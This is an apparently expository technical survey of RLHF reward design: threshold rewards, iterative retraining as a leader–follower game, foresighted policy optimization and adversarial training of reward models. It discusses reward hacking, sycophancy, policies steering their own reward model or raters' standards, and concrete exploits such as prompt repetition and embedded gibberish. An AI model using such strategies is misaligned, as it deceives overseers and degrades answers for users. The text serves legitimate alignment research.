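The threshold can also give a fairly good answer the same reward as a worthless one. In the three-response example from the start, the base policy already averages 0.912, so the threshold is above answer B's utility of 0.8, and B gets 0, as does the worthless answer C. With $\beta$ and the bound both equal to 1, the thresholded reward raises the mean utility to 0.957, compared with 0.927 when $U$ is the reward. But the policy gives answer C 0.49% of the time instead of 0.40%. A designer who cares more about avoiding terrible answers than about the average might prefer to use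 $U$.

### Finding the threshold from samples

The threshold depends on the policy's average, which in turn depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues get around this by writing the condition in terms of the base policy. Let $k=\exp(B/\beta)$, the factor by which the full reward multiplies a response's weight, and define

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[w(y)\,(U(x,y)-m)\big],\qquad w(y)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } U(x,y)\ge m\\ 1 & \text{if } U(x,y)<m.\end{cases}$$

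$F$ is zero exactly when $m$ equals the mean utility of the resulting policy. It falls as $m$ rises, so it has only one root, and *bisection* can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. In the political example, $F$ is positive at 1 and negative at 2. At the midpoint, 1.5, it is 0.55, so the root is between 1.5 and 2. At the next midpoint, 1.75, it is −0.17, so the root is between 1.5 and 1.75. A few more steps give 1.69.

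For a real language model, Wang and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over a sample of responses from the base model, usually ten. This takes little computation and doesn't need the policy's Hessian. But a small sample can miss a rare good response. In the political example, a sample of ten contains no neutral answer 35% of the time, and the designer then has nothing to compare the left-leaning answer with.

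A sharp threshold also gives very different scores to two responses that are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly use a smoothed version,

$$r(x,y)=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(U(x,y)-m(x))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steep the step is. At $\alpha=0$ every response gets $B/2$ and the policy stays at its base. As $\alpha$ grows, the reward approaches the sharp threshold.

### Steering Qwen and Llama

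Wang and colleagues tested the smoothed reward on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, and SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies. They used public reward models from the Skywork family to represent the user's utility.

The experiments changed how the models chose each token without changing their weights. One method, ARGS, takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text so far with each one added, and combines the scores with the base model's probabilities. The other, controlled decoding (CD), trains a small network to predict the score of the finished response. The table gives the average reward-model score on 1,000 test prompts. The last column shows how often, on 300 of those prompts, GPT-4 rated the answer produced with the threshold reward at least as highly as the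 one produced with the learned reward.

| Model and prompts | Method | Base model | Learned reward | Threshold reward | Win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, SHP | CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
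| Llama, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The threshold reward had the highest score in every row. It also beat two simpler ways of rescaling the scores. Its win-or-tie rate over the six rows averaged 66.8% against the learned reward, 69.6% against rescaling by the sample's minimum and maximum, and 66.7% against rescaling by the sample's mean and standard deviation. Measures of diversity and coherence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues left out CD on Llama because it barely improved on the base model even with the ordinary learned reward.

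The win-or-tie rates are less impressive than they look because ties count in the method's favour. If 34% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67%. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, which probably produced a fair number of ties.

In an ablation on Qwen and SHP, Wang and colleagues replaced the threshold reward with two simpler bounded rewards. Capping the learned reward at $B$ gave 3.29 with ARGS and 2.96 with CD, and the CD result was hardly better than the base model's. Capping gives every response above $B$ the same reward, so it does not move the policy toward the best of them. Using the sample mean as the threshold gave 3.30 with ARGS and 3.18 with CD, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the full method.

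The comparison with the sample mean is fairly close to the theory, because the root of $F$ is the mean of the base policy's scores when $k=1$. Wang and colleagues clip $k$ at 2 for numerical stability, although the bound and penalty in some of their tests would allow values as high as 1,800. They also reduce $B$ for prompts on which the sampled scores are close together. Their experiments therefore support a threshold somewhat above the base model's average, but don't test the exact optimum.

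### When the learned reward is wrong

The theory corrects for the base model's tendencies, but it cannot correct errors in the learned reward because it assumes that this reward is the user's utility.

Reward model 1 from the three-response example makes such an error by giving the worthless answer C a score of 2. Suppose a designer trusts these scores and computes the exact threshold reward with a bound of 2. The table compares that reward with using the scores directly and with using a threshold computed from $k=2$, as in the experiments.

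| $\beta$ | Mean $U$, learned reward | Mean $U$, exact threshold | Mean $U$, threshold from $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.594 | 0.981 |
| 0.2 | 0.321 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

At $\beta=1$ the threshold reward helps a lot, cutting answer C's share of the output from 2.9% to 1.5%. Answers A and C both score above the threshold, so both get a reward of 2, and C no longer gains from its higher score.

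At lower $\beta$, the exact threshold can reduce true utility substantially. A weaker penalty lets the designer steer the policy further towards C, which the reward model rates very highly, so the average the designer expects rises, and the threshold rises with it. Once $B/\beta$ passes 2.05, the threshold exceeds 1, so answer A gets no reward and C alone gets the full reward. At that point the mean true utility drops from 0.970 to 0.854, while the average learned score doesn't change.

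Clipping $k$ at 2 avoids this by keeping the threshold at 0.96. Answer A always gets the full reward, and C's share never rises above 1.7%. In this example, clipping, which is done for numerical reasons, protects against reward errors much better than the exact solution does. It would not help if the overrated answer were common, because every response that crosses the threshold gets the full reward.

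Since all scores lie between 0 and $B$, no response can become more than $\exp(B/\beta)$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. By the earlier bound, this also limits the overestimate at the trained policy. These limits are only useful when $B/\beta$ is small. When a method such as ARGS bounds the score of every token, the limits add up over the response. Wang and colleagues bound the KL divergence by $TB/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens, or 960 nats for 128 tokens at one of their settings.

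They did find that bounds help in practice. When they gave the learned reward more weight in ARGS, the average score rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers at least as good as the base model's. Capping each token's score at 2 prevented this reward hacking, even at the highest weight they tried.

They also tested the method with a flawed reward model. Adding random noise to the scores lowered the result for Qwen on HH-RLHF only from 3.33 to 3.31. Independent noise is a mild test, however, because it doesn't consistently favour any kind of bad answer. In a harder test, they steered with one reward model and evaluated with another. When they steered with Skywork's Llama-based model and evaluated with its Qwen-based model, the threshold reward scored 3.40 and the learned reward 3.20. When they steered with the Qwen-based model and evaluated with UltraRM, from another developer, the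 threshold reward scored −4.52 and the learned reward −4.58. The Qwen-based model and UltraRM disagreed on 40% of pairs of responses, so most of the gain seems to depend on the steering model being right.

### Would a lower $\beta$ do the same?

In the political example, rewards of 0 and 3 at $\beta=1$ produce the same policy as $U$ at $\beta=1/3$. A designer who controls the penalty could therefore have kept $U$ as the reward and lowered $\beta$ to 1/3.

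With more responses, the two approaches differ, and lowering $\beta$ can be better. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that for any limit on the KL divergence from the base policy, exactly one policy has the highest expected reward, and it is the usual best response to $r$ for some $\beta$. If $r$ is the true utility, no reshaped reward can do better at the same KL divergence.

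In the three-response example, with a bound of 1 and $\beta=1$, the threshold reward reaches a mean utility of 0.957 at a KL divergence of 0.095. Using $U$ as the reward with $\beta=0.23$ reaches the same utility at a divergence of 0.081 and reduces answer C's share from 0.49% to 0.02%.

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because their designer has to keep $\beta$ fixed and limits the range of the scores, not the KL divergence. Which limit is better depends on which risk matters more. A limit on the range caps how much likelier a rare exploit can become, while a limit on the KL divergence allows a larger increase for a few rare responses if the rest of the distribution hardly moves.

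Wang and colleagues argue that their method does more than retune $\beta$, because the threshold varies by prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own reward strength. That could help if the reward model's scores are too close together on some prompts. But if the scores were accurate utilities, a single $\beta$ for all prompts would be optimal under a limit on the average KL divergence.

The experiments include a version of this comparison. Wang and colleagues looked for the $\beta$ at which the ordinary learned reward worked best before the answers started to deteriorate, then used that value for every method. The threshold reward still performed better. But they also tuned two further settings for it, $B$ and $\alpha$, choosing from fifteen combinations on validation prompts, and they didn't match the methods by KL divergence.

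Best-of-n is another way to optimize the reward more strongly without reshaping it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that for long outputs, best-of-n comes close to the optimal policy for a given KL limit, even when each token depends on earlier ones. The proof assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring parts of the text.

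Reshaping is most clearly useful when the designer can't change the penalty, for example when another developer trains the policy. The designer would still need to know roughly what base model and penalty that developer will use, since the threshold depends on both.

### From decoding to training

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on the threshold reward, which they leave to future work, and their decoding tests are only a partial substitute. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest combined score, whereas the theory assumes that the policy samples from its best-response distribution. In the political example, a greedy policy switches to the neutral answer only if the reward gap is more than $2.2\beta$. With $U$ as the reward, it would always give the left-leaning answer, and with rewards of 0 and 3, it would always give the neutral one. Greedy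 decoding can therefore make reshaping look more effective than it would be for a policy that samples.

Reshaping might also speed up policy training. Low reward variance is one cause of slow training, and scores near 0 and $B$ vary more than the original ones. In the political example, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.81. But a long training run gives the policy many more chances to find overrated responses than ten samples per prompt do.

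Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, did train policies on reshaped rewards, but to anticipate how answers would be sampled after training. Developers often apply best-of-n to a trained model, and the policy that does best on a single try may not do best under best-of-n. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any such sampling procedure, ordinary RLHF with some transformed reward leads to the best policy. Computing that reward exactly is impractical for a language model, so they approximate it by replacing each score with the share of the base model's answers that it beats, and then adjusting the result for the number of samples. Policies trained this way won 3–8% more often than those from other methods when both used the intended sampling procedure.

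Replacing scores with ranks also removes most of the benefit of an extreme score. Under reward model 1, the change would cut answer C's lead over A from 1 to about 0.3 and raise A's lead over B from 0.2 to about 0.5. Answer C would still rank first, so a policy trained with a weak enough penalty would still choose it.

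## Repeated retraining: when the policy moves first

A reward designer leads only while the reward model stays fixed, and in *iterative RLHF* that isn't long. The developer trains the policy for a while, has people compare some of its new outputs, retrains the reward model on those comparisons, and then resumes training the policy. Retraining is meant to correct the reward model's errors on the kind of text the policy now writes, but it also lets the policy's outputs help determine its later rewards.

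In the three-response example, retraining works well. A policy trained on reward model 1 with a weak penalty gives the worthless answer C almost every time. People then judge C, retraining lowers C's score from 2 towards 0, and the policy goes back to answer A. The correction is easy because each response has its own score. In a real reward model, the scores depend on shared parameters, so training on a judgment about one response also changes the scores of others.

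### Who leads?

Several papers describe this loop, or something close to it, as a leader–follower game. In *PARL*, the reward model leads. Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues reversed the order in 2024 with STA-RLHF, in which the policy leads and the reward model retrains in an inner loop. Gauthier and colleagues use the same order and call it the natural one. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGPO, in which the policy also leads, but the follower is an imagined adversary that chooses the worst plausible human preferences. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (SLHF), both players are policies.

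| Method | Leader | Follower | What the order assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, from Chakraborty and colleagues | Reward model | Policy | The policy trains almost to its optimum after each change in the reward. |
| STA-RLHF, from Makar-Limanov and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | The reward model retrains almost to its best fit after each change in the policy. |
| FPO, from Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | As for STA-RLHF, and the reward model has only one best fit. |
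| SGPO, from Xu and colleagues | Policy | Worst-case preferences | True preferences are within a known distance of the recorded ones. |
| SLHF | Policy that answers | Policy that refines the answer | The follower sees the leader's actual answer. |

Gauthier and colleagues base their order of moves on timing. If the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates, the policy moves first and the reward model responds to each update. The same argument would support PARL's order if the policy trained to convergence between reward-model updates. If each trains to convergence in turn while treating the other as fixed, neither leads. They can then settle at a Nash equilibrium, which may be worse for either of them than leading.

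A similar question arises in *actor-critic* methods, which are reinforcement-learning algorithms in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward they will lead to. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues make the actor the leader because what the critic has to estimate depends on the actor's policy. The critic learns a best response to each policy, and the actor then follows a hypergradient that accounts for this response. The case for making the policy the leader in RLHF is much the same, since the policy determines the reward model's data.

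SGPO and SLHF address other problems. Xu and colleagues prove that if the true preferences are within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded ones, the policy's regret grows at most in proportion to $\epsilon$. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Their follower therefore represents possible noise in the labels, not a reward model that learns from the policy.

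SLHF drops the reward model because a single score per response cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35% in the order B, C, A, and 25% in the order C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B (65%), B to C (75%) and C to A (60%). A reward model would rank A first if fitted only to comparisons of A with B and B with C, but would rank B first if fitted only to comparisons of B with C and C with A.

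The SLHF leader instead chooses A, the answer that does best against its strongest rival. A wins 40% of comparisons with C, whereas B wins only 35% against A, and C only 25% against B. Given A, the follower replies with C. If its own answers are then fed back to it, it replies to C with B and to B with A, so a user with any of the three rankings soon sees their favourite. In tests on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower's answers beat those from both RLHF and a method based on simultaneous play. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with.

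### The policy's effect on its own reward

Gauthier and colleagues ask what a policy would do if its training accounted for how the reward model will change. For example, suppose a policy chooses the length $y$ of an answer, and the true utility is $U = 4y - y^2$, which peaks at 4 when the length is 2. The reward model scores the answer as $r = wy$ and can only adjust the weight $w$. Training also subtracts a penalty of $0.1y^2$ from the reward, which stands in for the KL penalty.

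For a fixed $w$, the policy's best length is $5w$. If the policy keeps producing answers of length $y$, retraining on them moves $w$ towards $4-y$, the value that scores them correctly. If each retraining step is small, the length settles at 3.33 and the weight $w$ at 0.67, where the true utility is only 2.22.

Now suppose the policy's training takes retraining into account. After retraining, an answer of length $y$ will score $(4-y)y$, its true utility. The length that maximizes this score minus the penalty is 1.82, which gives a true utility of 3.97.

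The two calculations differ by one term in the gradient. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\nu^*(\theta)$ for the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's outputs, and $V$ for the average learned reward minus the penalty. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}V\big(\nu^*(\theta),\theta\big)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\frac{d\nu^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\nu}}_{\text{effect through retraining}}.$$

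Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the *parameter-steering gradient*. Ordinary iterative RLHF leaves it out, so its gradient in the example is $w - 0.2y$. But increasing the length by one unit also lowers the retrained weight by one unit, which reduces the policy's reward by $y$.

| Length | Retrained weight | Ordinary gradient | Effect through retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
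| 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 1.82 | 2.18 | 1.82 | −1.82 | 0 |

At a length of 3.33, ordinary training makes no further changes, although shorter answers would be much better. The reward model scores the policy's current answers correctly, so a developer who compared those scores with human judgments would find no error. But it scores other lengths incorrectly, giving an answer of length 2 a score of 1.33 when it is worth 4. In terms of the earlier bound on regret, the whole problem is that the reward model underestimates the best policy.

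### Why foresight can recover the true utility

Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training on a different reward. If the reward model minimises squared error, this *effective reward* is

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-k(y)\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big).$$

The factor $k(y)$ measures how strongly training the reward model on response $y$ affects the average score of all the policy's outputs. Calculating it requires the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss. When $k$ is positive, the extra term lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones.

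The effective reward is exactly $U$ in one common case, where the reward model is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, fitted to the policy's outputs by least squares with no penalty on the constant. The errors average zero, because otherwise changing the constant would improve the fit. The average score of the policy's outputs therefore equals their average true utility, so a policy that maximises its average score after retraining also maximises its average true utility. In this model, $k$ is 1 for every response.

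This holds even for a reward model that gives every response the same score. Ordinary training on that score would not improve the policy. But better answers raise the average label, which raises the score after the next retraining. A policy trained with the full gradient would therefore learn to give better answers, just as if it had trained directly on the human labels.

The effective reward contains $U(y)$, so computing it would require asking people about each response, which a reward model is meant to avoid. The exact equality also depends on people giving numerical ratings. Comparisons don't determine the constant. Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar term for comparisons, which depends on how much the reward model overestimates a response's chance of beating a reference response. If the reward model has no constant, $k$ can be negative for some responses, and the exact term then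 favours the overrated ones among them.

### Alignment collapse

Training without the retraining term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs fails to make the reward model accurate. In their description, each time retraining corrects one overestimate, the policy has already moved to another region where the scores are wrong.

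They also prove a version in which the reward model never gets the data it needs. The policy chooses a list of numbers $y$, and the reward model scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers. With a penalty on the size of $y$, the policy's best choice always points in the same direction as the weights. Training the reward model on that choice can only scale the weights up or down, so their direction never changes. If the initial weights don't point towards the best answer, the policy never reaches it. Even along the line it explores, the policy settles beyond the best point, as in the example with answer length.

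The proof depends on the reward model being too simple to represent $U$. If a reward model can represent $U$ and is fully retrained on a policy that gives every response some probability, it will match $U$ everywhere. The policy then has no error to exploit, and the retraining term disappears.

Their experiments support this. In one, the policy chose ten numbers, the true utility had a single sharp peak, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem. So did training the small network on all past data, which let the ordinary policy approach the peak. Keeping the last 500 samples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help.

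A developer may therefore avoid collapse without any foresight, by using a larger reward model and keeping all past comparisons. The retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues also favoured keeping them all. It is harder to know how large a reward model must be for a language model's outputs, because $U$ may be far more complicated than a single peak.

### Adding the missing term

To prevent collapse, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), which adds an estimate of the missing term to the policy's reward. Because inverting the Hessian is impractical for a large model, they replace it with the identity matrix and consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. Under squared error, the simplified correction is

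$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\nu r(y)\|^2.$$

The squared gradient norm measures how easily the score of $y$ moves when the reward model trains on $y$. The coefficient $\gamma$, which is 0.5 in the table, sets the strength of the correction.

| Response | $r$ | $U$ | Squared gradient norm | Correction | Reward with FPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately scored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Underrated | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.85 |
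| Overrated | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Overrated, with a score that moves easily | 2 | 0 | 4 | −8 | −2 |

Under reward model 1, answers A and C could be the accurately scored and overrated responses with a norm of 1. They tie at $\gamma = 0.5$, so the policy prefers A only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. At $\gamma = 1$, both would get their true utility.

More generally, the reward with FPO is a weighted combination of $r$ and $U$, with a weight on $U$ of $\gamma$ times the squared gradient norm. If that weight is above 1, the correction overshoots, as in the last row. We should expect FPO to do better than the ordinary policy in the experiments, because only FPO receives $U$ as part of its reward. In one test with a linear reward model, the weight on $U$ was 1.2 at the best answer, which left $r$ with a weight of −0.2. FPO got close to the best answer, while the ordinary policy increasingly exploited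 irrelevant dimensions. In the neural-network experiment, FPO again had access to $U$ and reached the peak.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a *lookahead* version that doesn't need $U$. For numerical ratings, it uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model:

$$r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y).$$

If a response scores 2 but is worth 0, and has a squared gradient norm of 1, one training step on it with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its score to 1.8. The change of −0.2 is the simplified correction multiplied by the learning rate. A falling score therefore suggests that the response is still overrated, so the policy gets an additional penalty for it.

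This calculation assumes that the reward model has just trained on the response in question. For a new response, the method depends on training having moved its score along with the scores of similar responses. If an exploit is unlike anything people have judged, its score will barely have moved, and the lookahead version will give almost no warning.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked in the neural-network experiment. Even so, the simplified correction and the one using the inverse Hessian pushed the policy in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

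### The Llama test

Gauthier and colleagues then tried FPO on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. The ordinary version trained on the answer with the highest learned reward, and the two FPO versions on the one with the highest corrected reward. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer.

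The trained policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers that were not labeled by policy.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
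| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The result for the lookahead version is weak. Its win rate falls to 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test accounts for variation across questions but not across training runs.

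The version with true preferences did clearly better, but it received the simulated human's judgments on all eight candidates in every round, while ordinary training received a judgment only on the candidate it had chosen. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training the same number of judgments, or simply choose the candidate the simulated human liked best.

The simulated human is the test's greatest weakness. It was a frozen copy of the same Llama model, and its "utility" for an answer was the likelihood it assigned to the text, averaged over tokens. The correction therefore favoured answers that the original model was likely to write. A KL penalty has a similar effect, but neither the answer selection nor the policy update included one. The policies trained with FPO may have done better partly because they stayed closer to the original model. Comparing them with that model, or with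 ordinary training plus a KL penalty, would have helped settle this.

The judge had instructions to punish confident false statements, which may have favoured caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary policy correctly answered that none do, while the FPO policy with true preferences said it couldn't provide information. On other questions, FPO corrected real errors, such as the ordinary policy's claim that people use only about 2% of their brains.

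In the experiment, the lookahead method correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a candidate about 93% of the time. In 224 of the 500 rounds, its correction changed which answer the policy trained on. Gauthier and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. The whole pipeline took about ten hours, and all the training ran on one laptop.

### When the labels can be wrong

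The argument that foresight is safer depends on people's labels being true. It is strong if, as Gauthier and colleagues assume, there is a fixed $U$ that people report correctly. Retraining will then eventually expose an overrated answer, so a policy that anticipates retraining gains nothing by relying on one.

Let $L(y)$ be the rating that people actually give. The retrained reward model fits $L$, so $L$ replaces $U$ in the effective reward. Suppose answer C is still worthless but so convincing that people rate it 1.5. It was rare in the old data, and the current reward model gives it only 0.5, so an ordinary policy chooses answer A, which scores 1. With a squared gradient norm of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the correction for C is $-(0.5-1.5)$, or +1, which raises its reward to 1.5. The term meant to discourage exploitation now leads the policy to an answer that misleads people.

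An ordinary policy might also arrive at C once people had rated enough examples of it and the reward model had learned to score it highly. Until then, a reward model that hasn't learned what persuades people offers some protection, which foresight removes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates. But with truthful ratings and the least-squares model described above, no policy can make its average score after retraining exceed its average true utility. Sycophancy is rewarded after retraining if people overrate agreeable answers, as ChatGPT users may have done before the GPT-4o update.

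A policy might also change how people rate later answers. For example, if its outputs gradually convinced people that long answers are thorough, $L$ itself would depend on the policy. The full gradient would then include another term, which rewards changing people's standards in the policy's favour. FPO, as Gauthier and colleagues define it, omits this term because their $U$ doesn't depend on the policy. A method that measured the policy's full long-run effect on its ratings would include it.

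### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before iterative RLHF was common. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that the same problem can arise with human feedback, since one way to score better is to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

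They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a system learns. An incentive is *hidden* if the training method doesn't respond to it. A recommender that trains only on the current click can't learn that today's article will change tomorrow's audience. In these terms, ordinary iterative RLHF hides the policy's incentive to influence the reward model, and FPO deliberately reveals part of it.

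Krueger and colleagues tested how easily such an incentive becomes apparent. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next step. The designers want an agent that considers only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a sign that the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its future inputs, much as a policy might do to get a more favourable reward model.

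Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but with large populations they often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate had better inputs, so they scored higher and were copied. Even without population-based training, the Q-learning algorithm cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because its current and previous choices were correlated.

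A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected whether they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. The users were simulated and the recommender was a very small network, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in real services.

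An RLHF developer could unintentionally create a similar outer loop by running several versions of the pipeline through many rounds of retraining and keeping the settings that lead to the best human ratings. Even if each policy's training treats the reward model as fixed, this selection favours any version whose outputs have made later ratings more generous. Leaving out the retraining term would then no longer hide the incentive.

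Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so if one learner improves its future inputs, another gets the benefit. In most settings of the cooperation test, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the simple algorithms, but it did not work well in the simulated news service.

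## Training an opponent to find a reward model's errors

A developer can also look for a reward model's exploitable errors before the real policy finds them. The developer trains a temporary policy, or *opponent*, against the reward model, labels the responses that exploit its errors, retrains the reward model on them and discards the opponent. This approximately solves the leader's problem by simulation, without a Hessian, because the opponent's training run shows how a policy might respond. Ordinary retraining also uses a policy's outputs, but a developer can train an opponent specifically to find errors.

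Training the opponent requires a way to distinguish an exploit from a good answer, since both get high scores and nobody can compute $U$. Most methods use disagreement between separately trained reward models as a sign of error.

### One opponent against one reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It uses the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and a second reward model, $R_2$. For each response, the opponent receives

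$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the base policy's responses, and the constant $C$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. Training therefore pushes the opponent toward responses that $R_1$ scores above average and $R_2$ scores very low.

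Suppose $R_1$ is reward model 1 from the three-response example and $R_2$ scores all three responses correctly. Answer B fails the threshold of 0.932. With $\lambda = 10$, answer A earns the opponent $1-10=-9$ and the worthless answer C earns it $2-0=2$, so the opponent learns to give C. The large $\lambda$ matters when both models score a response well but one scores it higher. A response that scores 5 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$ would earn 3 at $\lambda=1$, more than C, but −15 at $\lambda=10$. In a test with a gold model, giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

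Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the base policy's average. They pair each one with an above-average response from the base policy and label the base policy's response as better, without asking human raters. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch, and train a new opponent against it. The attack stops working after two rounds.

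The automatic labels rely on extreme disagreement indicating low quality. In the gold-model test, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on the opponent's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to which of two ordinary responses is better.

They also attacked three public reward models and asked people to judge 50 pairs of responses per method. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the response that people considered worse.

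| Reward model | Adv-RM opponent | Ordinary policy trained for too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The Llama-Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model did the same for text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

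To test the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the retrained reward models. These policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that a developer can be less precise about when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so this score would hardly have revealed the improvement. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

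### A game between two language models

Formenti and colleagues train two opponents together, a leader and a follower. They use five preference models, each of which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that the first is better. They measure disagreement as the variance of the five predictions. The leader generates a response $y$, and the follower, given $y$, is trained to generate an alternative $y'$ that makes the models disagree about which is better. The leader is trained to generate responses that make this difficult.

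With $\pi$ for the leader's policy and $\omega$ for the follower's, the game is

$$\min_\pi\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')\big]+\tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\|\omega_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weights $\tau_L$ and $\tau_F$ keep each player close to its starting model. If both are positive, the game has exactly one equilibrium:

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)=\frac{\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,e^{\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')/\tau_F}}{Z_F(x,y)},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Z_F(x,y)^{-\tau_F/\tau_L}.$$

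The follower's policy is the usual RLHF solution with disagreement as the reward. The normalising constant $Z_F$ is large when the follower can cause a lot of disagreement, so the leader avoids responses that allow this.

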